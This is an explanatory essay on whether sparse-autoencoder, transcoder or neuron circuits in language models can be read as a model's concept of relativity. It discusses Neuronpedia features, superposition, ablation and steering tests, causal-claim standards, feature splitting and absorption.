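# Can a causal circuit in a language model be read as knowledge of a concept?

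## What is being claimed, and the parts of a language model it refers to

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the numbers the model computes along the way. They look at which inputs change these numbers and how altering the numbers changes what the model does. Researchers sometimes find that altering a small set of them changes how a model writes about one topic, such as relativity. Some then describe the set as the model's concept of that topic, which is a much stronger claim than the experiment supports.

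It is easy to find parts of a model to make such a claim about. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users search some 50 million internal quantities of open models, most of them called features. A feature is an internal quantity, usually a direction in the model's activations, that researchers treat as one unit and describe with one short label. Neuronpedia's listings include one from Gemma 3 4B and one from Gemma 3 27B, two open Google models with roughly 4 and 27 billion parameters, and one from GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller OpenAI model.

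| Model | Layer | Label | Some of the ten words it raises most | Share of tokens on which it is active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | "theory of relativity" | relativity (2.94), sayang (2.65), eradish (2.47) | 0.040%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15 | "special relativity" | Raila (0.21), Юрий (0.20), lakini (0.19) | 0.007%, about 1 in 14,000 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | Einstein and his theories, relativity in particular | Einstein (1.20), physicist (0.94), relativity (0.87) | 0.014%, about 1 in 7,000 |

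The number after each word is how much the feature's direction by itself raises that word's score as the next word. The scale differs across models, so only the order within a row means much.

In the 4B listing "relativity" comes first, which seems to support the label, but the other nine entries include a Malay endearment, a carriage-return character and what is probably the tail of "horseradish", and neither "Einstein" nor "spacetime" appears. The label is also not independent evidence, because Neuronpedia had another language model write it from short text excerpts and those same ten entries. Nothing in the 27B output list supports the label. Its top ten include a Kenyan first name, a Russian one and the Swahili for "but". This counts against the label without refuting it, because the list leaves out what later layers do with the feature, and layer 15 is only about a quarter of the way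 through that model. The GPT-2 list is the most coherent of the three, but "Einstein" comes first and "relativity" fifth, so the list fits a feature for Einstein and the physics associated with him just as well as a feature for the theory.

None of the three listings reports what happens to the model's text when someone switches the feature off.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every input.

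At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between positions. In the text "Einstein's theory of", it can carry information from "Einstein" to "of", where the model predicts the next token. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works at each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden values, applies a simple nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each hidden value belongs to a unit called a neuron. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored direction for every token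 in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). It is therefore reasonable to speak of one contribution among many, and to subtract it.

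### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Some neurons respond mostly to one concept. Many others respond strongly to several things with no apparent connection, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is that the model has more things to represent than it has neurons. In an invented case with four neurons and six topics, each topic could activate a different pair: relativity uses neurons 1 and 2, tennis 1 and 3, rain 1 and 4, chess 2 and 3, opera 2 and 4, and bread 3 and 4. Neuron 1 then responds to relativity, tennis and rain, which would baffle someone who looked only at that neuron. The pairs still identify the topic as long as few topics come up at once. But a text that mentions both relativity and bread activates all four neurons, as does one that mentions tennis and opera, so the active neurons don't show which two topics are present.

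This kind of packing is called superposition. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis for large models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Researchers also disagree about how bad neurons are as units, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests.

### What a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder learn

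If topics correspond to combinations of neurons, one can try to learn the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler model that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b + e

The directions d₁ to d_M make up the dictionary and are the same for every input. The weights f are the feature activations. The autoencoder computes them anew at each token, and nearly all of them are zero. The vector b is a constant, and e is the error, the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. In the invented case, the direction for relativity is (1, 1, 0, 0). If the neurons' values are (4.1, 3.9, 0.2, 0), the dictionary can represent them as relativity at strength 4, with an error of (0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0).

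For the Gemma dictionaries, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic loss that adds the squared length of the reconstruction error to a penalty on the number of active features. It then uses a version of the penalty that aims for a chosen number of active features. A stronger penalty results in fewer active features but a larger error. The loss does not refer to relativity or any other topic. Training finds directions that reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, and people assign meanings to those directions afterwards.

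The GPT-2 feature in the table belongs to a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on the residual stream. The two Gemma features come from transcoders, which do a different job. A transcoder takes the vector x that goes into an MLP and predicts the vector y that comes out:

y = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b + Wx + e

A transcoder's features compute their activations from x, but their directions add up to y. A sparse autoencoder's feature therefore describes something present in the activations at one point, while a transcoder's feature describes a step in the MLP's computation that detects one pattern and writes another. This makes the two kinds of relativity feature different kinds of object, even where their labels agree. Both Gemma transcoders also include the extra term Wx, a linear shortcut that handles whatever the MLP merely passes along, so the dictionary doesn't need features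 for it. Part of what the layer does with relativity may go through that shortcut and belong to no feature.

Both Gemma transcoders have about 262,000 features and use the sparsest available setting, "small". The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* defines this as a target of 10 to 20 active features per token, and Google generally recommends the "medium" setting of 30 to 60. The choice matters to anyone building on these two listings because McDougall and colleagues got better reconstructions when they allowed more active features. They also state as known that sparse autoencoders introduce error and miss some features that wider dictionaries capture. A model could therefore represent something about relativity well, but the transcoder could leave it in the error term e, which feature labels don't cover.

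Researchers can partly measure how much of a model's computation the features miss. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to their own layer and every later one. When the original model predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model chose the same word half the time. To study a single prompt, they add the errors back in so that the output matches exactly, but they warn that the two models may still reach it by different mechanisms.

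Papers use "concept" and "feature" loosely, which causes some problems. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) calls every dimension of its sparse autoencoder a learned "concept", which assumes something one might want to test. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, defines a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have, and an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence of a single concept. Barez and colleagues also require a feature associated with a concept to be causally relevant to it. By that standard, being listed is not enough to show that any of the three listed quantities is a feature of relativity.

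### Circuits, and three ways to intervene

A circuit is a set of features together with the causal connections between them and to the output. For example, Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it answered "DAG". In their graph of the computation, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote that word's first letter, and these feed others that promote "DAG" as a whole. This description is simplified. Their pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

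Researchers compute the connections inside the replacement model, so they check those connections by altering features in the original model. There are three common ways to do this.

Ablating a feature means setting it to zero, or to its average value, and observing the change. With a sparse autoencoder, setting a feature to zero means replacing x with x − f·d, which leaves every other feature and the error unchanged. For example, one could ablate the GPT-2 feature on the prompt "Einstein's theory of" and measure how much the probability of "relativity" falls.

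Patching replaces a feature's value on one input with its value on another, so that x becomes x + (f_other − f)·d. For example, one could take the feature's value from "Darwin's theory of", insert it into the run on "Einstein's theory of", and see whether the model becomes less likely to predict "relativity".

Steering adds or amplifies a feature to push the model's output toward a chosen result. It changes an activation x to x + α·d, where d is the feature's direction and α is a strength the experimenter picks. For example, one could add a physics feature's direction while the model answers a question about gardening, and see whether physics appears in the answer.

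For a transcoder, the same edits apply to the MLP's output. Each edit changes only the feature's own contribution. If another feature or the error term also contains the same information, ablating the feature can leave the text unchanged even though its label was right.

### One topic, many candidate features

A second copy is a real possibility here, because GPT-2 Small alone has several features related to relativity. Neuronpedia lists a feature at layer 2 that is very similar to the layer-4 feature, again with "Einstein" first (1.19) and "relativity" lower down (0.78). Another, at layer 10, has a label about theoretical physics and Einstein's theories of relativity. A feature at layer 8, from a different dictionary, has a label that mentions only a person called Albert, probably Einstein. A feature at layer 11 represents physics in general, or something close to it. It raises "physics",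 "Newton", "quantum", "relativity" and "Einstein" by nearly equal amounts, and it is active on 0.402% of tokens, almost thirty times as many as the layer-4 feature.

The Neuronpedia label for a feature in Llama 3.1 8B describes it as active on the word "relativity" and its equivalents in other languages, such as 相對 in Chinese, and as a sign of Einstein's theory. But 相對 on its own is the ordinary Chinese word for "relative", so the feature may be responding to the word in each language rather than to the theory.

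This is why claims about concepts usually concern a selected set, meaning several features that researchers choose for their joint causal effect. A set can cover the person, the word and the physics at once, and it can include duplicate features that would hide the effect of an ablation if left in place. But a set also produces an effect more easily. If researchers remove enough features related to Einstein, the model will probably write worse about relativity whether or not any of them represents the theory. Even a set that has the expected effect may not capture every way the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues point out that a single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request without being the only way the model represents refusal.

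They define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. For relativity in physics, those contexts would include a passage about clocks on fast-moving satellites, even if it never uses the word "relativity", but not an essay on moral relativity. What must be true of a set of features like these for it to be the model's concept of relativity?

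## Stating the claim so that it can fail

The answer depends on how much someone means by "the model's concept of relativity". The phrase can stand for at least four claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Claim A: the features respond to text about relativity.
- Claim B: changing the features changes what the model writes about relativity.
- Claim C: when nobody intervenes, the model's computation about relativity runs through the features.
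- Claim D: the features are the model's knowledge of relativity.

A researcher who reports only "a relativity concept" can retreat from claim D to A when a test fails, and readers may not notice. It is better to state at the start which claim is being made and what result would refute it.

Claim A is about what activates the features. It can be tested by running the model on passages that weren't used to choose or label the features. The claim fails if the features stay inactive on a passage about time dilation that never uses the word "relativity", or if they are just as active on an essay about cultural relativism.

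Testing claim B requires an intervention. The claim fails if ablation, patching and steering all leave the model's answers about relativity unchanged, or if editing random features changes them just as much. B can hold without A, since a feature whose direction raises the probability of the word "relativity" could be inactive on nearly all physics text, and steering with it would still produce text about relativity. A can also hold without B, because later layers may not use the features or other features may carry the same information.

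Steering is weak evidence for claim C, because amplifying a feature can give it an effect that it never has in normal use. Better evidence comes from the values the features have on prompts that the model answers correctly. Removing those values should change the answer, and restoring them should bring it back. If the model answers just as well without the set of features, its answers don't depend on that set. The set may still take part in the computation, with other components taking over when it is removed, so a researcher should decide beforehand whether C means "depends on" or "takes part in".

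Claim D requires C. The set must also support the range of inferences that make up the theory, however they are worded, and removing it should leave other knowledge intact. D is false if ablating the set stops the model from completing "Einstein's theory of" but the model still infers that a fast traveller ages less. Even if D passed every test, whether to call the result "knowledge" would depend partly on what one takes a concept to be, which philosophers dispute.

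### Prompts on which Einstein and Newton disagree

Each pair of main test prompts contains the same question about what happens, once according to Einstein and once according to Newton.

| Question | Einstein | Newton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with a clock at rest, a moving clock runs | slow | at the same rate |
| A ship travels at 60% of the speed of light. When 10 hours have passed by Earth's clocks, the ship's clock has advanced by | 8 hours | 10 hours |
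| Two ships approach each other, each at 60% of the speed of light as seen from Earth. Measured from one ship, the other's speed is | about 88% of the speed of light | 120% of the speed of light |
| Lamps at the front and rear of a moving train flash at the same moment for someone on the platform. For a passenger they flash | at different moments | at the same moment |
| Someone heats a sealed box. Its mass | rises very slightly | stays the same |

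The two halves of a pair share almost all their words. If an intervention merely damages the model's handling of clocks or English, the model should do worse on both halves. If it does worse only on Einstein's half, the cause must be something that differs between the halves, which is either the theory or the name.

A model could have memorised that "slow" goes with Einstein, so a second group of prompts requires the same inferences but replaces the names "relativity" and "Einstein" with assumptions. Half of these prompts begin "Everyone measures the same speed for light, however they move", and the other half begin "Time passes equally for everyone, however they move". These are also the prompts to translate, because if the translations kept the word "relativity", a feature for that word in many languages, like the Llama feature described earlier, could pass. In German, for example, one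 can ask about "eine bewegte Uhr" (a moving clock) without using "Relativität".

Some plausible prompts are based on a wrong answer. For example, a clock on a GPS satellite runs faster overall than a clock on the ground, because the weaker gravity at that height speeds it up more than its motion slows it down. A prompt that uses it as an example of a moving clock running slow would therefore have the wrong expected answer.

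The other prompts cover things that often accompany relativity in text:

- the word without the physics, such as the title of M. C. Escher's print "Relativity", or a definition of cultural relativism;
- nearby physics, such as why the pitch of a passing siren drops;
- Einstein's biography, such as the city of his birth.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. Suppose that in some training data all doctors are male and all male people are doctors, and a researcher finds a neuron that makes a model choose the masculine article "el" in Spanish. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, in which case the choice involves no such bias. Text in which the two always coincide can't show which one the neuron detects. Relativity, its name and its inventor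 coincide almost as reliably, so someone has to write prompts that separate them.

### What each pattern would mean

The next table gives the expected result of ablating a set that represents exactly one of four things. "Falls" means the model's answers get worse.

| Prompts | Theory of relativity | The word "relativity" | Einstein | Physics in general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Einstein's half of a pair | falls | holds | falls | falls |
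| Newton's half | holds | holds | holds | falls |
| Einstein's answers, without the names, in any language | falls | holds | holds | falls |
| The word without the physics | holds | falls | holds | holds |
| Nearby physics | holds | holds | holds | falls |
| Einstein's biography | holds | holds | falls | holds |

Results from real sets will be less clear-cut. If answers get worse on every row, the edit has probably damaged the model in general. If they get worse on the nameless prompts in English but not in German, either the set is specific to English text about relativity or the model has a separate route for German. If they get worse on the clock questions but not on the heated box, the set covers time dilation at most, and D fails for the theory as a whole. If no answers get worse, the model may not use the set, or other parts of the model may do the same job, and ablating the set alone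 can't show which.

The way the answers get worse also matters. If the model switches from "slow" to "at the same rate" on Einstein's half, it has lost what separates the two theories and kept the rest. That is much better evidence for a relativity set than if the model starts writing nonsense.

Only prompts that the unmodified model answers correctly can show a fall, and some languages may have few such prompts. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B scored 57% on psychology questions in English and 8% in Swahili. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. An ablation could hardly make the Swahili answers worse, so "holds" would mean nothing there.

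### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Researchers often summarise such results with the words "sufficient", "necessary" and "specific", which have looser meanings here than in logic. Song and colleagues give them definitions that can be tested directly. They looked for features that were prominent when a model solved problems in English and absent when it failed on the same problems in another language. They call a set of these features sufficient if activating it improves answers in the other language, necessary if suppressing it worsens answers in English, and specific if random or excluded features don't have the same effect.

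On 311 maths problems with Gemma 2 9B, steering with the selected set raised accuracy in Korean from 49.2% to 52.4%, while a random set of the same size lowered it to 46.8%. In Vietnamese, the selected set raised accuracy from 48.2% to 51.8%, but the random set raised it to 52.3%, so the gain doesn't show that the selected set is sufficient. There is better evidence that the same set is necessary, because suppressing it lowered English accuracy from 56.9% to 52.1%, while suppressing random features lowered it only to 55.5%. These differences are small. One problem is about 0.3 percentage points, so the gain in Thai (48.2% to 49.2%) is three problems.

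For relativity, the set is necessary in this sense if ablating it lowers performance on Einstein's half of the pairs. It is sufficient if patching its values from Einstein's half into Newton's half moves the answer from "at the same rate" towards "slow". Specificity can be tested in two ways, and a set can pass either test and fail the other. Song and colleagues test whether other features would have had the same effect. The prompt table tests whether the same features affect other topics, which is what specificity means from here on.

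All three results hold only for the edits and prompts tested. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) add that a failed necessity test doesn't show the feature is irrelevant, since a redundant pathway may have taken over.

### Which evidence supports which claim

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability papers often draw a stronger kind of conclusion than their experiments allow. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

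Evidence from one rung of the ladder doesn't support a claim on the rung above. The lowest rung is association. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that shows refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. The middle rung is intervention. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows they affect refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that they are the refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new attacks. The top rung is counterfactuals, which concern a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

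On this ladder, claim A needs association and claim B needs intervention. Joshi and colleagues would put C and D at the top, because they treat "computes", "represents" and "stores" as counterfactual language, and necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input. They are right that an average effect over many prompts doesn't show that the set mattered on each of them. But an effect on a particular input seems easier to test in a language model than in medicine, where nobody can give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and keep everything else fixed.

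The other half of their argument, about identification, raises the harder problem. Evidence identifies an explanation only if it rules out the alternatives, and even well-run interventions often fail to rule out several of them. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, an experiment can't separate the theory of relativity from the word "relativity" if every prompt contains both. They also apply this to steering. If a direction reliably makes a model more polite, the experimenter has found a way to control politeness. To say that the model represents politeness with that direction, one would also want the direction to work on other kinds of text and leave other behaviour unchanged.

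Joshi and colleagues also checked 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study, and found that 53.5% used language that could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. This figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 made the first annotations under human oversight, and when the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%. Agreement among seven models on claim strength fell short of the threshold the team had set in advance. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the figure as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. Their own paper is inconsistent about the verb "encodes", which the annotation guide places on the top rung, while the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A claim that names the measurement avoids this ambiguity, as in "ablating these 12 features lowers the score on Einstein's half by 60%" (the numbers are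 invented).

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence within each type of claim instead. Their table, in shortened form, is:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A description of a feature is right | selected examples that activate it | the description predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples | it also survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
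| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | correlation on training data | held-out performance against a relevant baseline | tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision, checks for confounding and leaked data |
| The feature has a role in the mechanism | features active together, or behaviour changes without adequate controls | a targeted intervention has the predicted effect | changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways or of the circuit's connections |
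| The feature can control a task | a few selected successes | improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | matched baselines, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Claim A corresponds to the table's first row, B to the last and C to the third. D has no row. By the table's standards, the Neuronpedia labels for relativity have only weak support so far, because a model generated them from text that activates the features. The survey's standard for mechanisms is more lenient than that of Joshi and colleagues, since one successful, targeted intervention counts as moderate evidence. The survey rates it no higher partly because an edit can produce the right answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

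Lamsiyah and colleagues add the rule that a control must preserve whatever the claim says should stay the same. Prompts that test a claim about the theory must therefore keep the physics, but their wording can change. If a feature stops responding when the prompts describe the theory without naming it, that can refute the claim that the feature represents the theory, but not the claim that it represents the word, since a feature for a word may stop responding when the word is replaced.

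### Fixing the test before looking

Even a well-stated claim is hard to refute if the researcher chooses the test after seeing the results. The choice of measure alone can determine whether an experiment shows no effect, a moderate one or a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on Einstein's half the unmodified model gives "slow" a probability of 90% and "at the same rate" 5%, and that after ablation the figures are 60% and 30%. Accuracy hasn't changed, because "slow" is still the more probable answer. The probability of the right answer has fallen by a third. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities has fallen by 76%, from 2.89 to 0.69. "At the same rate" also has more tokens than "slow", which lowers its probability. One solution is to number the two options, ask for the number, and swap the order in half of the prompts.

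The wording of the prompt matters as much. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a study in which amplifying a sentiment circuit in Gemma 2 2B raised the F1 score for classification, which combines precision and recall, by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another. A researcher who chose the template after seeing the results could report either gain.

The relativity set might have to meet three conditions to pass, again with invented numbers. Ablating it must lower the log ratio on Einstein's half by at least 50% across 200 held-out pairs that the unmodified model answers correctly. It may lower the score by at most 10% on Newton's half, nearby physics and biography. The drop on Einstein's half must also be larger than the drop from ablating 95 out of 100 random sets of the same size. A set that lowers the log ratio by only 40% fails, and researchers can't then reinterpret the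 result as "partial encoding".

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes this case and also shows how it can go wrong. McCann, an independent researcher, set four numerical thresholds for explaining a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. On one, the mismatch between explanation and model was 1.74 times the limit, which McCann reports as a near-miss. Two others required predicted and measured effects of interventions to correlate above 0.99. The method originally planned for the predictions did badly, giving negative correlations in three of five training runs. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity, apart from a small numerical error. The thresholds stayed the same, but the explanation could no longer fail them. It passed, and McCann says plainly that passing shows nothing about whether the explanation is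 right.

A plan can also test the wrong claim. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) scores proposed experiments on a three-point scale. A plan gets the top score if it can distinguish the hypothesis from nearby alternatives, one point if it is relevant but leaves important alternatives open, and zero if it tests something else. Ablating a set on the prompt "Einstein's theory of" and measuring the effect on the word "relativity" would get one point at best as a test of D, because ablating a feature for the word or for Einstein would give the same result.

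Recording the plan takes little work. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, the researchers wrote their predictions and decision rules to a file before collecting the data. They stored the file's timestamp and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They note that the record is local, not in an independent registry, so readers still have to trust them about the date. They also list the predictions they computed only after the experiments.

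### Is this too strict for exploratory work?

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for when they open a dictionary of 262,000 features. Requiring a hypothesis and a pass mark at that stage could prevent the discoveries that later become hypotheses. Lamsiyah and colleagues see discovery as one of the better reasons to use a sparse autoencoder, and recommend simpler methods when the target is already known. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) take this objection further, arguing that interpretability should aim for useful results on well-chosen test tasks, whether or not anyone has found the model's true variables.

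Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers, built on sparse autoencoder features, that stopped working when the kind of text changed. This reply is convincing for anyone who wants to rely on the result later. It is less convincing for someone who needs a tool for one task and tests it on that task, but that person doesn't need claims C or D anyway.

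Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask authors to test each core assumption behind a causal claim, show how the conclusion changes if the assumption is false, or at least state what finding would count against it. None of the ten well-known papers they audited included what they count as a falsifiability test, though three had a partial substitute. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and one person did the coding, so the audit is weak evidence of how common the omission is. Lin and Liu reject the complaint that formal requirements are premature, because they are only asking authors to write down the assumptions their interventions already rely on. They exempt papers that make no causal claim, and they concede that disclosure sections could turn into boilerplate.

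The demands therefore depend on the claim, not on the stage of the research. Someone exploring a dictionary can report A, or B for a handful of prompts, as exploratory. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of how child-scale language models handle word reference, is an example of moving from exploratory to confirmatory results. The researchers used a pilot to write four hypotheses, each with a named test and a pass criterion, and reported the confirmatory results separately from the exploratory ones. One hypothesis had to reach significance in all nine cells of their training grid. For relativity, the equivalent would be to use half of the questions to select features and repair bad prompts, such as the one about the GPS clock, and to leave the other half unopened until the feature set and pass criteria are final.

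## Choosing the units and selecting the set by intervention

The plan should also specify which list of features researchers will select from on the first half of the questions, because they can only find sets made up of features on that list. GPT-2 Small alone has several dictionaries, each with different features. Researchers could also select from the model's own neurons, which don't require a second model.

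### What changes with the size of the dictionary

A large dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which is called feature splitting. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Ablating "the San Francisco feature" would therefore remove something different in each dictionary.

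Larger dictionaries also have features for things that smaller ones lack. By a rule of thumb from the same study, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens is likely to get its own feature only if the dictionary has about a billion working features. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. A model can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature, because several features can specify it together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A model could similarly represent relativity through features for Einstein, light and time, and a search for a single relativity feature would then find nothing.

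In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a complete and final list of features. They added features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 Small to smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, which was then included twice. In one dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size.

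They also found features that seemed to merge several simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can instead have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training penalises active features, so it favours the nine combinations, even though they add no information.

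To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on the model's activations. The feature for Albert Einstein split into components for "scientist", "Germany", "famous person", space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Relativity isn't on the list, but it could be in the part that the decomposition missed, since the components explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary's directions. The components do seem to be meaningful, because GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time when it saw only their descriptions, compared with 20% for guessing. If ablating this Einstein feature made a model worse at relativity, any of these components could be responsible.

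### Features that stay silent when they should be active

Absorption, a different problem, can make a correct label look wrong. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that isn't active on the word "short". The information about the first letter is still present. In a similar case in *A is for Absorption* (2024), another feature carried it and affected the model's output while the feature for that letter was inactive.

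The training penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents physics by a direction w₁ and relativity by a direction w₂, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Text about relativity is also about physics, so its activation is w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary that keeps the physics feature but points its relativity feature along w₁ + w₂ needs only the relativity feature, at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has the lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their strengths. Its physics feature is therefore inactive on all text about relativity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states the general result for any feature that is active only when a broader one is.

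Absorption can cause both false negatives and false positives in the tests for relativity. A broad relativity feature might not activate on a passage about time dilation because a narrower feature has absorbed it. It would then fail the test for claim A, and ablating it would not change the answers to the clock questions, even if the model does treat them as questions about relativity. If the relativity feature has absorbed the physics feature, ablating it on those questions removes both relativity and physics, and the worse answers may come from the loss of physics.

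To measure absorption, researchers first train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the direction for a word's first letter. They then pick the features that best detect the letter and count the cases those features miss (*Tree SAE*, 2026). The survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Both Gemma transcoders with a relativity feature are large and use the sparsest setting, so they may be particularly prone to absorption if the trend also holds for transcoders. However, first letters are an unusually clear-cut case, and a probe can only detect what a person expected to find. According to the survey, a dictionary can differ from the expected list of features and still describe the model correctly.

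*A is for Absorption* found that tuning a dictionary's settings reduces the problem without removing it. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to training objectives that are computed on each sample separately, and reports less splitting and absorption with a method that also rewards consistency across samples. For now, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Someone testing a claim about relativity should report results for every size tried, because picking the best one afterwards is as misleading as picking the best prompt template. Dictionaries of the same size also differ if their training starts from different random numbers.

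### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems, since they have no reconstruction error and nobody has to choose how many there are. Researchers moved away from them partly because it seemed to take many more neurons than features to account for a behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M, a very small model, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Fewer than 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

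In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison put neurons at a disadvantage. Earlier comparisons used the entries of an MLP's output, each of which mixes all the hidden values. Arora and colleagues used the hidden values, which are neurons in the strict sense, and this made the sets about 100 times smaller. They closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders by using a better estimate of each neuron's effect, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values on the prompt. With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect scores on the verb task, roughly the same as the number of features needed with a sparse autoencoder.

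A small set of neurons can still have complicated connections. An experiment that started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections rather than neurons needed about 100,000 connections to keep more than 80% of the performance. Verb agreement is also only a choice between two word forms, so it is weak evidence of how many neurons a theory would need.

Their study of state capitals deals with something closer to a concept. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Altering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most top answers from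 the capital to the state. These results are good evidence that the neurons affect the steps their descriptions suggest, but weaker evidence that the six groups are the whole computation, because the other 234 neurons also had large estimated effects.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons in modern models never needed untangling. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, which runs from strongly negative to strongly positive values. Cammarata thinks that what looked like superposition is mostly neurons branching out into related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself",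 which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, a neuron that responds to relativity, tennis and rain, like the invented one earlier, would be rare.

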